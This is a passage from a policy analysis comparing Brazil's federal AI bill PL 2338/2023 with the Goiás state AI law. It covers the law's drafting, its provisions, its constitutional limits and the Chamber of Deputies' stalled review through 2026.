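It would probably be best for the law to list the triage tool as high-risk from the start and for the health regulator to set the technical requirements and revise them as evidence comes in.

### What the Senate accepted

The Senate chose something close to that mixture in December 2024. It also made the preliminary risk assessment optional, which partly addressed Prado's objection in September to making companies document an assessment of every AI system and keep it for five years. The table compares ITS Rio's demands on risk and research with the text the Senate passed.

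| ITS Rio's demand | Met? | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No risk categories fixed in advance | No | Articles 13 and 14 list banned and high-risk uses |
| Risk grading by sector | Partly | Sector agencies settle technical details, and regulators can add high-risk uses |
| Evidence and public participation when the categories change | Yes, for additions to the high-risk list | Regulators must first carry out an impact analysis and allow public participation |
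| Exemption for scientific research already on the market | No | The exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market |

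## The Goiás AI law and the bill in the Chamber of Deputies

Goiás, a farming state in central Brazil, passed its own AI law while PL 2338/2023 was waiting in the Chamber of Deputies. Governor Ronaldo Caiado's bill reached the state assembly on 13 May 2025, according to *Brazil* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules. The assembly approved it unanimously, according to *IA com sotaque goiano*, an opinion piece in the local newspaper O Popular. Caiado signed it on 19 May as Complementary Law 205.

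### Who wrote it

Wikipedia's biography of Lemos credits him with leading the drafting of the Goiás law and traces the proposal to a public consultation by ITS Rio and Abranet, with Lemos as chief coordinator. Official documents do not confirm this. The legislative record attached to Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025) names the governor as author and does not mention Lemos, ITS Rio or Abranet. This is weak evidence that Lemos did not lead the drafting, because a governor's bill carries the governor's name whoever drafts it.

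According to ITS Rio's *O que queremos da Inteligência Artificial?* (2025), the consultation ran for six months in 2024 and more than 1,300 people registered on its website. Another 3,000 or more attended talks and hackathons at Campus Party technology festivals in São Paulo, Recife and Goiânia, the capital of Goiás. ITS Rio published the percentage of contributions on some topics (23% were about controlling risk, 17% about competitiveness and 14% about jobs) but not the total number of contributions. Not everyone who registers comments, so the number of active participants could be much lower than 1,300.

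The consultation was also about national policy. The institute asked what Brazil wanted from AI, aimed the results at PL 2338/2023 and the federal government's AI plan, and did not mention a Goiás bill. Participants proposed ideas and gave opinions, but had no draft law to comment on. Rafael Arruda Oliveira, the state's attorney general, defended the law in *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205* (Oliveira, 2025), citing a federal consultation from 2019 and 2020 rather than the institute's.

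Still, the law has much in common with what ITS Rio heard. It includes the Goiânia workshop's recommendation to use renewable energy for AI, and the Recife workshop's recommendations to offer tax incentives for open-source AI and teach AI in schools. Article 76 also forbids the state to set up commissions from a single profession, such as law, to prepare AI rules. This is very likely a criticism of the Senate's Commission of Jurists. Lemos may well have had a large part in the text, but the consultation looks more like a source of ideas for the law than the process that produced it.

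The speed is awkward for ITS Rio because the same report contrasted the seven years spent on the Marco Civil with the rapid progress of PL 2338/2023, which took 19 months in the Senate.

### Main provisions

Article 2 forbids public authorities to presume that a lawful technology is risky while it is still in development or not yet in use. This is close to ITS Rio's request in May 2024 that the Senate drop risk grades fixed in advance. Companies may develop and sell AI for any lawful purpose, and audits are allowed only when absolutely necessary. Article 9 bans systems whose purpose is contrary to fundamental rights but does not list banned uses.

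Other articles are stricter. Autonomous agents, AI systems that act without continuous supervision, must have effective human oversight when they operate outside the law's test schemes. Agents that could harm fundamental rights also need periodic independent audits. AI built into physical devices needs independent audits in areas such as health, public security and transport. The law sets these duties in advance by type of system and area of use, the method ITS Rio had criticised.

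The law also says that statistical risk analysis, for example in credit and insurance, is not unlawful discrimination if evidence supports it. It forbids discrimination by ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or gender, but does not settle whether indirect discrimination is illegal, such as the postcode-based credit scores that Idec raised with the Senate. An applicant in Goiás could, however, see and contest the facts behind a score.

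The Goiás law requires state agencies to prefer open-source software and open AI models unless they can give a technical reason not to. This could reduce the dependence on suppliers that Souza warned about in 2022. However, the law does not define an open model, so an agency might be able to choose one that anyone can download but whose training data is secret.

The Goiás law creates a permanent sandbox for AI in general and another for autonomous agents. Companies testing agents must set limits on what the agents can do, obtain users' informed consent and be able to shut the agents down immediately. Agents that pass can receive a certificate and simpler regulatory treatment in Goiás. The state can relax only its own rules, so a company testing a medical agent would still have to follow federal health and data protection law.

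The Goiás law lets the state offer data centres tax incentives, credit and priority in its environmental licensing. It favours renewable energy, especially biomethane, a fuel that a farming state can make locally from organic waste. Its environmental conditions are fairly loose. For instance, operators have to reuse water only "when possible".

People can ask for the factual reasons behind an AI decision in a state service, contest the decision and have a human decide their appeal. If the system refuses a family a benefit, for example, an official can use AI to prepare the appeal but must make and justify the final decision. For essential services, a human must review an AI decision before it takes effect.

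The table compares three of these rules with the Senate's bill.

| | Goiás law | Senate's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | No list of banned or high-risk uses | Lists of both, and regulators can add high-risk uses |
| Crime prediction | Allows evidence-based risk analysis in public security, within the limits on discrimination | Bans some predictions about individuals and classifies other profiling as high-risk |
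| Human control | Human decision on appeals in state services, at any level of risk | Human oversight of high-risk uses, public or private |

The Goiás law gives people stronger rights than the bill to appeal state decisions that the bill would not class as high-risk. It is weaker in the private sector, because its general right to know about an automated decision does not apply if a human makes the final choice. For example, patients at a private hospital would not have that right if a nurse made the final triage decision, even if the nurse nearly always followed a tool's ranking.

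On crime prediction, Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted the Chamber to go the other way and widen the bill's ban.

### What a state may regulate

Brazil's Constitution gives the federal government sole power over civil law. In other areas, including education, research, consumer protection and the environment, Congress sets general rules and the states can add specific ones. Oliveira argued that the Goiás law stays within these limits because it promotes AI, governs the state's own use of it and leaves out civil liability for harm. He added that the Supreme Court presumes a state law valid when no federal law conflicts with it or covers the whole subject.

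This works well for schools, research grants and public purchasing, but less well for the rules on autonomous agents and AI in devices, which bind private companies. Oliveira also did not address Article 22 of the Constitution, which reserves "informatics" to the federal government and is an obvious basis for a legal challenge.

He expected the law to remain fully valid after Congress passed a national one. That seems too confident, because a later federal law on general rules suspends any part of a state law that contradicts it, and the ban on presuming risk could easily contradict a federal list of high-risk uses.

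### Putting the law into practice

*Inovação tecnológica em Goiás*, an academic study of the law, criticises it for lacking concrete instruments for carrying out and evaluating the policy. The criticism is fair about carrying it out, since many clauses permit government action without requiring it and funding depends on the budget. But for evaluation, the law requires regular reports and a public consultation after four years.

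The law's advisory council, the Núcleo de Ética e Inovação em Inteligência Artificial, supervises the permanent sandbox and reviews exceptions to the open-source rule. In August 2025 the state published the preliminary result of a public selection for the council's civil society seat (Secretaria-Geral de Governo de Goiás, *Edital nº 01/2025/SGG*, 2025). Caiado appointed the members in October (Estado de Goiás, *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025*, 2025). The law had given the council 90 days to approve its internal rules, but that deadline passed in August, before the council had any members.

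Steibel is one of the ten full members, and his alternate is Celina Bottino, who has also worked at ITS Rio. The decree lists both as AI specialists and does not mention the institute, but their appointment is the clearest official link between ITS Rio's staff and the Goiás law. The appointment concerns how the state applies the law, so it does not show who drafted it.

### The Chamber's special committee

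Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber, called the first meeting of a special committee on PL 2338/2023 for 20 May 2025, the day after Caiado signed the Goiás law. The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), names Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Hearings would come first, then Ribeiro's report and a committee vote.

*Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça, 2025) analyses the hearings, which ended on 30 September. Companies and business groups supplied 33.1% of the outside speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. The balance varied a lot by subject. At the hearing on national competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from the private sector, one-third from government and none from civil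 society.

The hearings reopened questions the Senate had settled, including how to grade risk and whether to create a new regulator or strengthen existing ones. Rodrigues and colleagues also identified subjects the Senate had not explored in depth, such as how federal and state AI policies should fit together. Their example of a state is Piauí, not Goiás.

The committee held a regional seminar in Goiânia on 7 November 2025. Eliomar Araújo de Lima, who coordinates the AI centre at the Federal University of Goiás, praised the state for its pioneering law and said the federal bill "protects well, but innovates little", according to *Informação Técnica*, the Chamber's summary (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025). His centre has a seat on the Goiás council, so he was not neutral in comparing the two.

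Lima suggested using technological maturity as a criterion for grading risk, and Joel Matos, of the industry-linked Instituto Euvaldo Lodi, made a similar proposal. Maturity is easier to measure than harm but a poor substitute for it, because a finished, reliable facial recognition system can still help police track people who have done nothing wrong.

The other main speakers were from two technology trade associations and OpenAI. None of the main speakers represented a consumer or digital rights group, so it is not surprising that they broadly agreed the bill was too strict.

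### What ITS Rio and its directors said

ITS Rio made its main 2025 criticism of PL 2338/2023 in a consultation report written in the institute's own name. The institute had surveyed more than 100 Brazilian AI applications and concluded that about 35% could count as high-risk. It also counted 56 duties in the bill, compared with 39 in the EU's AI Act.

The 35% figure is a useful warning that the high-risk category could be broad. It applies to the whole market only if the applications surveyed are representative, and the survey covered sectors such as health, where high-risk uses are common. The count of duties is weaker evidence, because one demanding duty can cost more than several simple ones.

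Lemos wrote about the Goiás law in his Folha column on 18 May 2025, the day before Caiado signed it. The summary of the column, *Goiás Approves the 1st Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Act* (Lemos, 2025), describes the law as an original model that takes account of Brazil's capacities and interests. He had told senators that the federal bill should be such a model. If he did lead the drafting of the Goiás law, he was also praising his own work.

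Branco spoke to the Chamber's committee as an ITS Rio director on 10 September 2025, at a hearing on copyright and generative AI. His slides, *Direitos Autorais e Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (Branco, 2025), contain the most specific changes to the bill that any of the directors proposed that year:

- Text and data mining, in which software analyses large numbers of works to find patterns, would be free.
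- Developers would pay for other training, and authors could license their works or opt out.
- The exemption for non-commercial uses would instead cover uses that do not compete with the normal exploitation of a work.
- An output that substantially reproduced a protected work would infringe copyright even if the training had been legal.

Under the third change, a company could sell a tool that studies how slang spreads through song lyrics, because nobody would buy it instead of the songs. A tool that generates replacement songs would not qualify. Whether a tool replaces the songs is a better test than whether the user makes money, since a free song generator can also take work from musicians.

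Free mining is harder to distinguish from paid training, because training a generative model also means analysing works for patterns. Branco proposed separating purely technical uses from expressive ones. But a developer could copy a collection of songs for research and later use the same copy to train a commercial music generator, so regulators would need to know what happened to the data after its first use.

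He also warned that developers could train their models abroad, and then Brazilian authors would receive nothing and Brazil would not gain competitive models of its own. That risk is a good reason to keep the rules workable, but almost any payment system that Brazil adopted alone would carry it.

Branco's position was more moderate than some of the industry's. Rodolfo Fücher, of the software association ABES, told the Goiânia seminar that Article 62 would make AI development in Brazil unviable because developers could not list every item of training data. Branco wanted to keep a disclosure duty under that article but require only a summary that met a minimum technical standard, such as machine-readable metadata.

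### The postponed vote

Ribeiro's report was still unfinished in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week and said progress depended on talks with the Senate. If the Chamber amends the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes. An agreement beforehand would make senators less likely to restore their own text.

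The Chamber postponed the vote again in July, and the campaign for the October elections followed. Ribeiro was still promoting Brazil's role in the digital economy in late August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In October 2026 the bill remained under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached.
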